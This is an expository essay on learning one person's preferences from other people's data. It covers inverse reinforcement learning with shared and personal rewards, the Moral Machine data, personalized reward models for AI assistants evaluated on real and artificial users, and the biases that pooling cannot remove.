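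A plausible explanation is that the other demonstrators' routes showed what everyone avoided, and one or two routes from the newcomer then showed which metal they liked. If so, the saving was so large because the demonstrators agreed exactly about three of the five materials and differed in a way their behaviour quickly revealed. Ana and her neighbours may disagree slightly about almost everything, which would take more data to learn.

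When neural networks represent the reward functions, keeping their parameters close together may not keep the rewards close, because a small change in some parameters can greatly change the predicted reward, while a large change in others hardly affects it. Gleave and Habryka therefore also tried meta-learning, which Kulveit compared to learning from a group. In each round, their algorithm trained a network on one task, then moved the starting parameters for the next round toward the trained ones.

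The test used a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side. One flag earned a reward and the other a penalty. When the rewarded flag was always on the same side, an algorithm could learn the reward from a handful of demonstrations, so meta-learning had little to add. When the side changed at random, learning a single task didn't work reliably even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-learning, which also used data from other tasks, failed too.

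### Learning from one person's other activities

Extra data about Ana can come from her own behavior on other tasks, as well as from other people. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, also kept several reward functions close to a common one, but all of them belonged to the same demonstrator. They assumed that a person has a baseline reward function and changes it as little as possible for each task. If Ana dislikes steep hills on the way to work, she probably dislikes them on the way to the shops too. An observer could therefore combine both kinds of trip to estimate how much she minds hills, while allowing for the different destinations.

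In ten simulated hilly landscapes, an agent took up to ten routes to each of as many as 16 destinations. Sharing a baseline significantly improved the correlation between the learned and true rewards. On average, the best results came from a penalty that grows more slowly than a squared penalty for large departures from the baseline. Such a penalty suits a problem in which most places are worth about the same on every trip but the destination is worth much more.

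Li and Burdick also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who sat on a force sensor and moved in the directions a physician told them to. Correlations between the learned rewards and the ideal rewards for following the instructions ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. The researchers took these figures to show which directions each patient found difficult. They don't measure how accurately the method learned what the patients wanted, since a patient who can't lean to the left may still want to.

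More recent work shows why it helps to observe varied activities. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) divided a robot's reward function into a known part for the task and an unknown "common sense" part for how to behave while doing it. For example, a household robot should handle delicate objects carefully whether it is mopping the floor or taking out the rubbish.

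The experiments used simulated robot arms and two simple rules that the researchers designed. One rule was to move at a target speed. When the algorithm learned from a single task, its robot imitated the expert's speed, but the learned reward function had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true reward. A new robot trained on that learned reward did not move at the right speed, even on the same task.

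The researchers then trained the algorithm on demonstrations with several targets within one task, such as drawers in different places. New robots reached 82–93% of the correct speed on that task but only 20–50% on other tasks. With demonstrations from six tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task outside those six. A new robot's average speed on that task was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true reward and 0.32 for a robot trained only to complete the task.

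An observer could therefore imitate Ana on her commute without having learned what she values. The observer should test the inferred reward function in a new situation, and varied demonstrations can make the function more likely to pass. But every expert in this study had the same common-sense reward, so the results don't show how well the method would work with demonstrators who disagree.

### A common task and a personal style

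People who share a goal may pursue it very differently. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite a study in which airline pilots differed so much in how they carried out the same flight plan that it was more practical to learn from one flight and discard the rest. Chen and colleagues wanted to use all the demonstrations without treating them as interchangeable. They gave demonstrators with style i the reward function

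Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ · Sᵢ,

where R₀ is the reward for the task, Sᵢ is the reward for the style, and αᵢ is a weight that the researchers set in advance. Two tennis players both want to win, for instance, but one likes to rush to the net and the other to counterattack from the back of the court.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine how to divide the reward, because we could move part of R₀ into everyone's style reward without changing anyone's behaviour. The method settles this by penalizing large style rewards, so whatever all the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in R₀, even if it isn't part of their goal. For example, if every player disliked running, the method would probably treat saving effort as part of the task.

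Chen and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated problems. One was to balance a pole on a cart, with 20 styles of balancing, and the other was to move a one-legged robot forward by hopping or crawling. They compared it with a standard algorithm that doesn't separate task from style. To learn the task reward, the standard algorithm used all the demonstrations together. To learn the style rewards, it learned each style separately. The figures below are correlations with the true rewards:

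| What the algorithm had to learn | Standard algorithm | Task and style separated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task: balancing the pole | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Task: moving forward | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Style: balancing (average of 20) | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Style: hopping | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Style: crawling | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The method improved the estimate of the common reward most, at least in the pole-balancing task. The gain for individual styles was smaller and less certain. For the 20 balancing styles, a one-tailed test gave p = 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

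They also had ten students teach a robot arm to play table tennis by moving it by hand. Each student recorded three examples of a push, a slice and a topspin, both forehand and backhand, for a total of 180 recordings. After training, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with its best stroke it returned 90%. The researchers told the students which stroke to play and kept only recordings that closely resembled it. The algorithm also knew which stroke each recording showed. The experiment therefore tested whether the method could separate strokes, and it gave no information about which stroke any student preferred.

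### What like-minded teachers reveal

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, proved in 2021 what an observer can learn about a common reward function when nobody has exactly that function. They assume that teacher i has reward weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is the common set of weights and ηᵢ is a random perturbation. Each teacher does what is best according to their own weights, and the observer sees one demonstration from each.

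The observer counts how much of each feature the demonstrations contain, giving less weight to later steps, and averages these counts across teachers. For commuters, the features might be time, cost and exercise. The observer then looks for a policy that produces the same averages. Since reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same feature counts earn the same reward under any weights. The matching policy therefore earns the same reward under w* as following a randomly picked teacher would earn on average, even though the observer doesn't know w*.

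With a limited number of teachers, the match is only approximate. To come within ε of the random teacher's reward with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 72 · d · ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers, where d is the number of features and γ is the factor by which each further step reduces the value of a reward. Suppose there are three features, γ is 0.9, and the observer wants to be within 1 point with 95% probability, when the total reward can't exceed about 17. The formula gives about 80,000 teachers, and a companion formula requires 38 steps from each. These numbers are sufficient in every case that the theorem covers, so fewer teachers may be enough in practice.

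But a random teacher isn't perfect by the standard of w*, because each teacher follows their own perturbed weights. If the perturbations are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to dσ. The result is near-optimal when the teachers are nearly alike, and the guarantee weakens as they differ more. Adding teachers doesn't necessarily remove the shortfall, because the observer averages their behaviour, including the effects of their perturbations.

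In the worst case, no algorithm can do better. Suppose people choose among a quick route, a scenic route and a compromise. The compromise is best under the common weights, but each person leans toward speed or scenery, and a third of them take each route. Noothigattu and colleagues show that, with some extra features, different common weights, which make the quick route best, could produce exactly the same split. Even the choices of infinitely many people would not reveal which route is best under the common weights.

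In easier cases, an algorithm can find the best option even when that option is unpopular. The researchers simulated 500 teachers, each choosing once among three options, and assumed that the perturbations followed a normal curve. Their algorithm always identified the best option according to w* over a wide range of settings, including some where the other two options were more popular.

The theorem is about the common reward function, which may differ from Ana's. Suppose the river path scores 1 point higher than the road under the common weights, and this difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2. Then about 31% of people prefer the road. An observer who knew w* perfectly and nothing else would recommend the wrong route to all of them.

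Whether this matters depends on what the perturbations are. Noothigattu and colleagues motivate their model with an analogy from John Rawls. Speakers of a language know its grammar but make mistakes when tired or distracted, and people may similarly share moral rules they follow imperfectly. If Ana's departure from w* is such a mistake, the common reward may describe what she wants better than her own behaviour does. If she simply likes the road, replacing her weights with w* would remove a real preference. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

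### Predicting answers to the Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) tested pooling on real people's choices. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can continue straight and kill three elderly people crossing against a red signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. By October 2017, over 3 million people had given more than 30 million answers.

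A typical session has 13 dilemmas, built from 20 kinds of character. Kim and colleagues reduced the characters and their circumstances to 18 features, such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on red. A respondent's weights give the value of saving someone with each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of these values over everyone it saves. The Bradley-Terry rule then turns the difference in value between swerving and staying into a probability of swerving.

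Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.3 for a child, −0.2 for an old person and −0.1 for someone crossing on red, with all other weights at zero. Swerving saves the three elderly pedestrians and is worth 3 × (−0.2) + 3 × (−0.1) = −0.9. Staying saves the child and the two adults and is worth 0.3. The difference is −1.2, so the model gives a 23% chance that this respondent swerves. For someone who ignores age but gives the same weight to crossing on red, the difference is −0.3 and the chance is 43%.

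Each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution for their group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ).

The average, w_group, represents the group's norms. The matrix Σ describes how much each weight varies between people and how the weights correlate. For example, people who place a high value on saving infants may also value saving pregnant women. Fitting the model to a sample of 99 Danish respondents produced both a group norm and noticeably different weights for individuals.

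To test its predictions, the researchers randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed a session, which gave them 130,000 answers. They sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. They compared four models:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy as the group grew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete pooling by character | One set for everyone, for each character and circumstance | Rose |
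| Complete pooling by feature | One set for everyone, for the 18 features | Rose |
| No pooling | A separate set for each person | Stayed flat |
| Hierarchical | A separate set for each person, drawn from the group's distribution | Rose |

The flat line for no pooling is expected, because that model can't use one person's answers to learn about another. Each person's eight yes-or-no answers aren't enough to determine 18 weights. A group of 128 people supplies 1,024 answers, which the hierarchical model can use to fill the gaps, as it does with shortened marketing questionnaires.

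The two complete-pooling models also improved as the group grew, so some of the benefit came from learning what respondents had in common. According to Kim and colleagues, the hierarchical model predicted a particular person's answers better than complete pooling by feature because it used individual weights, and better than no pooling because it used information from the group.

Response times gave some further support. Across 22,451 answers from 1,727 people in the United States, respondents tended to answer faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty. Kim and colleagues suggest that future models could treat a quick answer as evidence that a person saw a large difference in value. This could help distinguish someone who wants a thing strongly but chooses erratically from someone who wants it mildly but chooses consistently.

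I think this is good evidence that strangers' answers can improve predictions about an individual who has given only a few. It is weaker evidence about what the individual wants. The dilemmas are highly stylized, and respondents face no consequences for their choices. They also chose to visit the website, so they may not represent people who didn't. All 13 answers came from the same kind of dilemma, so a model could predict the last five correctly with weights that would fail on other kinds of decisions. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether moral principles learned in one setting apply in another.

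The test also treated each random sample of respondents as a single group. The Moral Machine's visitors came from over 180 countries, and the researchers say a group in their model could be a country, a culture or a region. Grouping respondents this way might have improved the predictions, or it might have left too little data in each group.

### Learning what values mean and how people rank them

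The weights in the Moral Machine model apply to features that the researchers chose, such as age. We may want a description in terms of values, such as safety or fairness, but it is often unclear what a value requires in a particular situation. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn both the meaning of the values and each agent's priorities. They start with a list of names for the relevant values and infer two things:

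- a grounding, which gives each outcome a score for how well it fits each value;
- each agent's value system, which is a set of weights on those scores.

Suppose the values for a commute are speed, safety and care for the environment. The bus might score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the river path 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If Ana's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the bus is worth 0.40 to her and the path 0.71. A neighbour with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would value the bus at 0.78 and the path at 0.55. They prefer different options even though they agree about which is safer.

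The method learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of them. Its result is easier to explain than a single reward number because an observer can say which values led to a recommendation. If people agree about the scores, their combined data can help establish them, leaving only the weights to be learned for each person. When people mean different things by the same word, a single set of scores can't be right for all of them, so pooling would not work well for a value like truthfulness, which participants in PRISM understood in several ways.

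Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated the method in two simulations, so it still needs to be tested on real people. In one, which involved firefighters, the main difficulty was learning what the values meant. In the other, which involved choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, correlations among the values made it hard to learn an agent's priorities. For example, if the safest route is nearly always also the greenest, we can't tell from Ana's choices, or from her neighbours' choices on the same roads, which of the two she cares about.

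## Do AI assistants learn a user's preferences better from other users' data?

Companies that build AI assistants collect many people's choices between replies and use them to train a reward model, which scores new replies by how much people will probably like them. Most reward models give every user the same scores, but researchers have recently built many that adjust the scores to the individual. In tests on real people, these models are usually one to three percentage points more accurate than a model trained on everyone's choices together. The gain is much larger in tests on artificial users.

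### How one score averages opposite tastes

Consider again the user who likes formal replies and the user who likes casual ones. Let d be the score a single reward model gives a formal reply minus the score it gives a casual one. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, d fits best when the predicted chance of choosing the formal reply equals the share of comparisons in which people chose it. If the two users contribute equally, that share is 50% and d is 0, and adding a million more comparisons from people like them would not change it.

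If 70% of the comparisons favour formal replies, d is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model then ranks the formal reply first for everybody, so it is correct on 70% of the comparisons but always wrong for people who prefer casual replies.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that a single reward model trained on all users' data predicted 49.9% of choices correctly on UF-P-2, no better than chance. The benchmark's artificial users care about different qualities in a reply. Real users agree with each other more than these artificial users do, so such a model usually predicts 60–80% of their choices.

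### A few common dimensions and a short list of weights

The main remedy is reward factorization, which applies the idea of shared dimensions and personal weights. The reward of reply y to request x for user u is

r(u, x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K · φ_K(x, y).

Each φ is a neural network's score for the reply on one shared dimension, and the weights w are specific to the user. During training, an algorithm adjusts the scoring dimensions and all users' weights together to best predict everyone's comparisons. For a new user, the algorithm keeps the dimensions fixed and fits only that user's K weights.

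Suppose there are two dimensions, formality and detail. Across users, the weight on each averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Ana has made five comparisons, and this is how the reply she chose differed from the one she rejected:

| Comparison | Difference in formality | Difference in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 |

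In the third comparison she gave up some detail for a much less formal reply, and in the fifth she put up with some formality to get a lot more detail. The algorithm looks for the weights that maximize

the sum of log P(Ana's choice) over the five comparisons − ½(w₁² + w₂²).

The first part favours weights that explain Ana's choices. The second pulls them toward the population average, as in partial pooling. The resulting weights are −0.79 for formality and +0.79 for detail. If Ana next chooses between two equally detailed replies, and one is a point less formal, the model gives a 69% chance that she picks that one. A pooled model would give 50%.

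Without the penalty that pulls Ana's weights toward the average, the algorithm would end up certain about her after five choices. This is because weights of −1 and +1 explain all five choices, but −10 and +10 explain them even better, and larger weights always fit better still.

Accuracy also has a limit that more data can't raise. If Ana's weight on formality is −0.79, she still picks the more formal of those two replies 31% of the time, so nobody could correctly predict more than 69% of such choices.

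Training doesn't name the dimensions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* labelled them by giving a language model ten comparisons from the users closest to each dimension and asking what drove their choices. The labels included "conversational & natural" and "empathetic & principled". Eight dimensions worked best on two of the data sets and twelve on the third. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only two dimensions, and adding more made little difference.

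### Other ways to use a short record

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues proposed a way to adapt a reward model to a new user without fitting any weights for that user. One network summarizes a few of the user's past choices as a hidden variable, a short list of numbers with some uncertainty attached. The reward model takes this list as an extra input alongside the request and the reply. But according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization*, when each user supplies little data, training can produce a model that ignores the hidden variable and so scores replies the same way for every user, as a pooled model does.

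Cai and colleagues keep the common dimensions and tune the starting point for each user's weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, is a form of meta-learning. For each training user, the algorithm starts from the same weights, adjusts them in one small step to fit a tenth of that user's comparisons, and tests the adjusted weights on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the dimensions so that the next such step will work better. A new user's weights should then need only a step or so. The algorithm also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly, because otherwise the starting point would mostly suit the majority.

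The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* estimates each user's tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. It represents each of the user's comparisons as a normal distribution over possible tastes, then combines these distributions, giving narrower ones more weight. The combined distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. The user's weight on each reward dimension depends on how close the combined distribution is to the one representing that dimension. When the difference in reward between two replies varies across the dimensions that matter to the user, the method moves its prediction toward 50%. For example, if the expected difference is 1, a variance of 4 across dimensions lowers the predicted chance that the user prefers the higher-reward reply from 73% to 65%.

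The method mostly makes the model's confidence more accurate. On PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of AI replies, the method's probabilities differed from how often users actually made those choices by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. An assistant could use such probabilities to decide when to ask the user a question instead of guessing.

A developer could instead paste the user's past comparisons into the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested what models learn from such a list by swapping the chosen and rejected replies, so that the list described someone with the opposite tastes. Yet 86% of the predictions that had been right stayed the same. The list greatly improved the models' accuracy on the training data, so they did use it in some way, but they may have relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked. The models had only 0.5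 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues instead use a form of test-time training, which changes some of the network's parameters for each past comparison so that replies resembling the chosen one score higher and replies resembling the rejected one score lower. This takes a single pass, without the usual slow retraining. When they reversed the comparisons, 78% of the previously correct predictions changed.

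*PerSPL* adds training data without asking users anything, by labeling replies that nobody has rated, which are easy to collect. It first trains on the real comparisons, then estimates how likely each user would be to choose a reply with a given score. It labels only the replies where this estimate is confident, then trains again on the real comparisons and the newly labeled replies.

Comparisons alone don't make this possible, because they only determine the difference in score between replies to the same request. Suppose a model scores two replies to one request at 101 and 100, and two replies to another at 1 and 0. Both rankings may be correct, but the scores still imply that the worse reply to the first request is far better than the better reply to the second. The method therefore pushes the average score of every pair toward zero. The guessed labels lowered accuracy for users in the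 training data by 3 to 6.5 points without this correction, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it.

### Results with real users

Three of these papers report tests on real people. PRISM participants scored several replies in each exchange, which researchers convert into comparisons. The second data set contains judgements of summaries of Reddit posts by 40 annotators, and the third comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different AI models. The table gives accuracy for new users, whose data played no part in training the common model:

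| Data | Source | Comparisons from each new user | Pooled | Personalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | Those from about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Reddit summaries | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% |
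| Reddit summaries | *PerSPL* | 50 | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | *PerSPL* | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The papers prepared the data differently and used different language models, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Each row shows the paper's own method, which always beat the pooled model, though rival methods often didn't. In Cai and colleagues' PRISM test, none of the earlier personalized methods clearly beat the pooled model, and two did worse by more than a percentage point. Their own method had a small lead when most of the methods used the same representation of the replies. A newer representation raised its score to 65.2%, but that gain didn't come from personalization.

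The largest gain in the table, 5.1 points for *PerSPL* on Reddit summaries, is partly due to a weak baseline. The pooled model it was compared with scored three points lower than Cai and colleagues' pooled model on nearly the same test, and *PerSPL* would have beaten theirs by only about two points. The guessed labels explain little of the gain, since the same model trained only on real comparisons reached 69.6%. The Chatbot Arena test had only 19 new users, and its results varied by two or three points from run to run.

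None of the main comparisons in these papers includes a model trained only on one user's data. The closest is a version of Cai and colleagues' model that kept the shared dimensions but trained each user's weights separately, without the tuned starting point. It correctly predicted 63.1% of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 64.2% for the pooled model, which ignored individual differences, and 64.9% for the full method. This order is expected from the arithmetic of partial pooling when records are short and people are fairly similar. A model that also had to learn the dimensions from one person's ten comparisons would presumably do worse than all three.

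More comparisons from a user help, but slowly. In the PRISM test of *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization*, the method's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had supplied only one comparison, which is when a good prior should matter most. *PerSPL* tested longer records with artificial users and found that raising the number of comparisons from 10 to 50 improved accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. By that stage, the user's weights were probably no longer the main problem. If a model wrongly estimates how detailed or accurate a reply is, knowing exactly how much the user cares about those qualities won't fix the prediction.

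Average accuracy could hide users whose choices these models predict badly. For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, Cai and colleagues' method predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. They treat these users as hard to learn, but chance alone would produce a similar figure. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had nine test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. Finding out whether the model is really less accurate for some users would take many more comparisons from each user.

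### Artificial users

Researchers can give artificial users any tastes they like and generate as many comparisons as they need. The gains in such tests are larger:

| Benchmark | Source | Pooled | Personalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UF-P-2 | Wang and colleagues | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | Wang and colleagues | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | Wang and colleagues | 48.8% | 61.3% |
| PersonalLLM | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 90.5% | 95.1% |
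| HelpSteer2 | *PerSPL* | 63.2% | 71.2% |

The benchmarks' design favours these methods. PersonalLLM simulates each user by drawing a random weight for each of ten existing reward models. The simulated user prefers whichever reply has the higher weighted sum of reward scores. Reward factorization assumes this same structure, so the benchmark tests whether a method can recover weights on shared dimensions when they exist, but not whether real people's preferences have that form. In HelpSteer2, people rated the replies on five qualities, but the users who weigh those qualities are invented.

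Meta Reward Modeling was evaluated in both kinds of test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments it beat the pooled model by about 20 points on UF-P-2, whereas Cai and colleagues measured a lead of less than one point on PRISM. Differences between the two datasets' users are a more likely explanation for this gap than any change in the method. UF-P-2 users seem to disagree about almost every pair of replies, so a pooled model has almost nothing to learn. PRISM users agree about many replies, contradict themselves on some, and may differ in ways that a few dimensions don't capture.

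Scores also depend on which replies a benchmark compares. A pooled model scored 90.5% on one version of PersonalLLM and 48.8% on another. The first version pairs the reply a user would score highest with the one they would score lowest, and most users probably agree on which is better. The same users would look far more divided on a benchmark built from near ties.

### How much do general reward models miss?

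Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to isolate what is personal about a preference. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second about 1.5.

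The best general model, which had no information about the user, picked the right reply 72–76% of the time, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one person wants and what most people want. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which any sensible answer might include. A small difference in quality may also have helped, because annotators rated the rejected replies 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness.

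When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. Ma and colleagues conclude that this gain of about 20 points reflects personal preferences that general models cannot infer. The gain is probably an upper limit on what personalization could add to such questions, because the same language model wrote the replies from the criteria and then used the criteria to tell them apart. That is easier than predicting what a real person will choose.

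Models designed for personalization did poorly. The best of those built on an 8-billion-parameter language model reached 60–68% accuracy. However, the benchmark contains only one question per user, so these models had no earlier comparisons to learn from, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. They also gave general reward models up to ten of the user's past posts, but the raw posts lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, accuracy did not fall, and it was often higher than with no information about the user.

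A reward model that predicts users' choices more accurately doesn't necessarily choose better replies. Ma and colleagues had six general reward models each choose the best of 16 replies to a question, and a language model judged the chosen replies against the user's criteria. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark ranked second of the six for the quality of its chosen replies. Across the six, the rank correlation between accuracy and reply quality was only 0.26.

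### Predicting what people value from their other answers

Choosing between two replies reveals tastes in writing at least as much as values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested values more directly. They rewrote the World Values Survey as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and recorded which ones each of 93,000 respondents had endorsed. The resulting data set, IndieValueCatalog, covers 253 questions about religion, trust, politics, happiness and much else. For 800 people, the researchers revealed up to 200 answers and tried to predict 39 others. These are the results when the possible answers to each question were reduced to broad positions, usually two:

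| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The answer of the single most similar respondent | 69.8% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| A small language model trained on other respondents, with 200 of the person's answers | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
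| GPT-4o, with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was given 200 of a person's own answers and still predicted their other answers worse than a method that always gave the world's most common answer. Its training data included a lot of text about people in general, but it had no survey data from other respondents to compare the person with.

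The method that did have those data was simple. It counted how many of the person's 200 answers each other respondent shared, then took a vote among the closest matches. This was almost nine points more accurate than using the worldwide majority, but it needed a large population. With only 1,600 other respondents, the vote was 70.4% accurate, and the single closest match did hardly better than the worldwide majority. A larger population contains people more like Ana, and a vote among several of them cancels out some of their peculiarities.

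This is the best result for pooling among real people in any of these tests, and it comes from using patterns in the data instead of a plain average. But the conditions were favourable. Two hundred answers is far more than an assistant usually has, and the survey asks several questions about each subject, so some of the revealed answers were closely related to the hidden ones. For example, if Ana has said that she never prays, it is easy to guess whether God is important to her.

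### Demographic groups or personal evidence?

Companies often know a user's age, sex and country before they know anything about the user's values. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that such facts are useful at that stage, since they improved GPT-4o's predictions by 5.5 points, almost exactly as much as 50 of the person's own answers did. Once GPT-4o had the person's answers, adding the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference, presumably because the answers already revealed most of what the facts could. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, did benefit from both, perhaps because it couldn't infer as much from the answers.

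These figures partly measure GPT-4o's beliefs about demographic groups. Given only the demographic facts, it did worse than predicting the worldwide majority answer every time, so it was probably relying on stereotypes that the survey doesn't support, or on poor guesses about what most people think. A fairer test would predict each person's answers from the recorded answers of people of the same age, sex and country. The survey's large national differences on religion and sexuality suggest this would work much better on those subjects than on most others.

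In 2025, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict a person's judgements from three kinds of information: demographics, examples of the person's other judgements, and a "value profile". Another language model writes the profile by reading the examples and briefly describing the values that seem to lie behind them. The examples were the most informative, followed by the profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples. Grouping people by similar profiles also explained differences in judgement better than the most predictive demographic grouping did.

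If an assistant has even a modest record of someone's judgements, it should use that record to find similar people, and rely on demographics mainly before it has one. A written profile loses some detail, but the user can read it. Ana could read in her profile that she dislikes formality and point out that she only dislikes it in emails from her bank, which she couldn't do with a weight of −0.79 on an unnamed dimension.

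## Which errors does pooling leave in place or add?

Averaging over many people removes mistakes that vary randomly from person to person, but not mistakes that people share or that the observer makes about all of them. It can also create errors by merging people whose differences the observer failed to record, or by leaving out some kinds of people.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Suppose people overstate how much they care about exercise because it sounds virtuous, so that every answer is b = 1 point too high. As before, true weights have a variance T of 1 and each answer has a noise variance S of 4. If the observer asks 20 strangers one question each, the usual 95% margin of error around their average is ±0.98, almost as large as the bias. With 50,000 strangers, the margin shrinks to ±0.02, but the average is still about 1 point too high, so the observer becomes nearly certain of a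 wrong figure.

If Ana overstates as much as everyone else, her own answers don't correct the overstatement. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of her mean and everyone's, so if both are 1 point too high, the estimate is too. This raises the expected squared error from 0.67 to 1.67 with two answers from her, and the error is still 1.09 with 40. If only Ana is candid, her estimate includes a fraction 1 − w of the strangers' overstatement, which is two-thirds after two answers and about a tenth after 40.

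The observer can't detect a shared error from the spread of the answers, because adding 1 to everybody's answer leaves the variance unchanged. The observer needs a second kind of evidence that the same error wouldn't affect, such as how people spend a free afternoon. If the two kinds of evidence differ by more than noise would explain, at least one of them is misleading, though the difference doesn't show which.

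People can also share a false belief. In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that this person knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted to go for a walk. If a website lists the wrong hours, a hundred people may make the same trip, and the observer will wrongly conclude that they all wanted a walk. Checking what people knew when they set out would expose the mistake.

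### Nine days of procrastination

The observer may also be wrong about how people choose. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The task takes 1 point of effort, and finishing it earns a reward R that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. The observer is trying to estimate R. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last.

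Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's behaviour. The first assumed that she chooses the best option apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that R was too small to make the work worthwhile, meaning she didn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finished on day nine, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very erratic choice. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue what is immediate, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care enough.

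A person who cares a lot about a paper might still put off working on it. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything D days away by 1 + D. The paper is worth 6 to her, doing the work is worth −1, and she will get her grade on day 12 whenever she finishes. On day 8, working today feels worth 6/5 − 1 = 0.2 and working tomorrow feels worth 6/5 − 1/2 = 0.7, so she waits. The same comparison favours waiting on every earlier day. On day 9 she can no longer wait, and working feels worth 6/4 − 1 = 0.5, so she does it.

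Suppose an observer watches 1,000 people like Alice for six days. The observer assumes that people who care about a task wait on 30% of days and people who don't care wait on 90%. Six days of waiting are then 729 times as probable from someone who doesn't care. If the observer started with no idea how many people care, they would conclude that only about one in 1,000 does.

Ana then gets a similar task and starts it on the first day. Without the strangers' data, an observer who thought the two possibilities equally likely would put the probability that she cares at 88%. Adding their data lowers that to 0.7%. Ana's behaviour was easy to interpret correctly, but the misinterpreted behaviour of 1,000 other people outweighs it.

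If the observer keeps watching until day nine, the pooled data do show that random slips can't explain why all 1,000 people finish that day. Slips could explain one person finishing on the last day. But if people tossed a coin each morning, half would finish on day one and only about two in 1,000 on day nine. The observer still has to look for this mismatch, and finding it doesn't show which other explanation is right.

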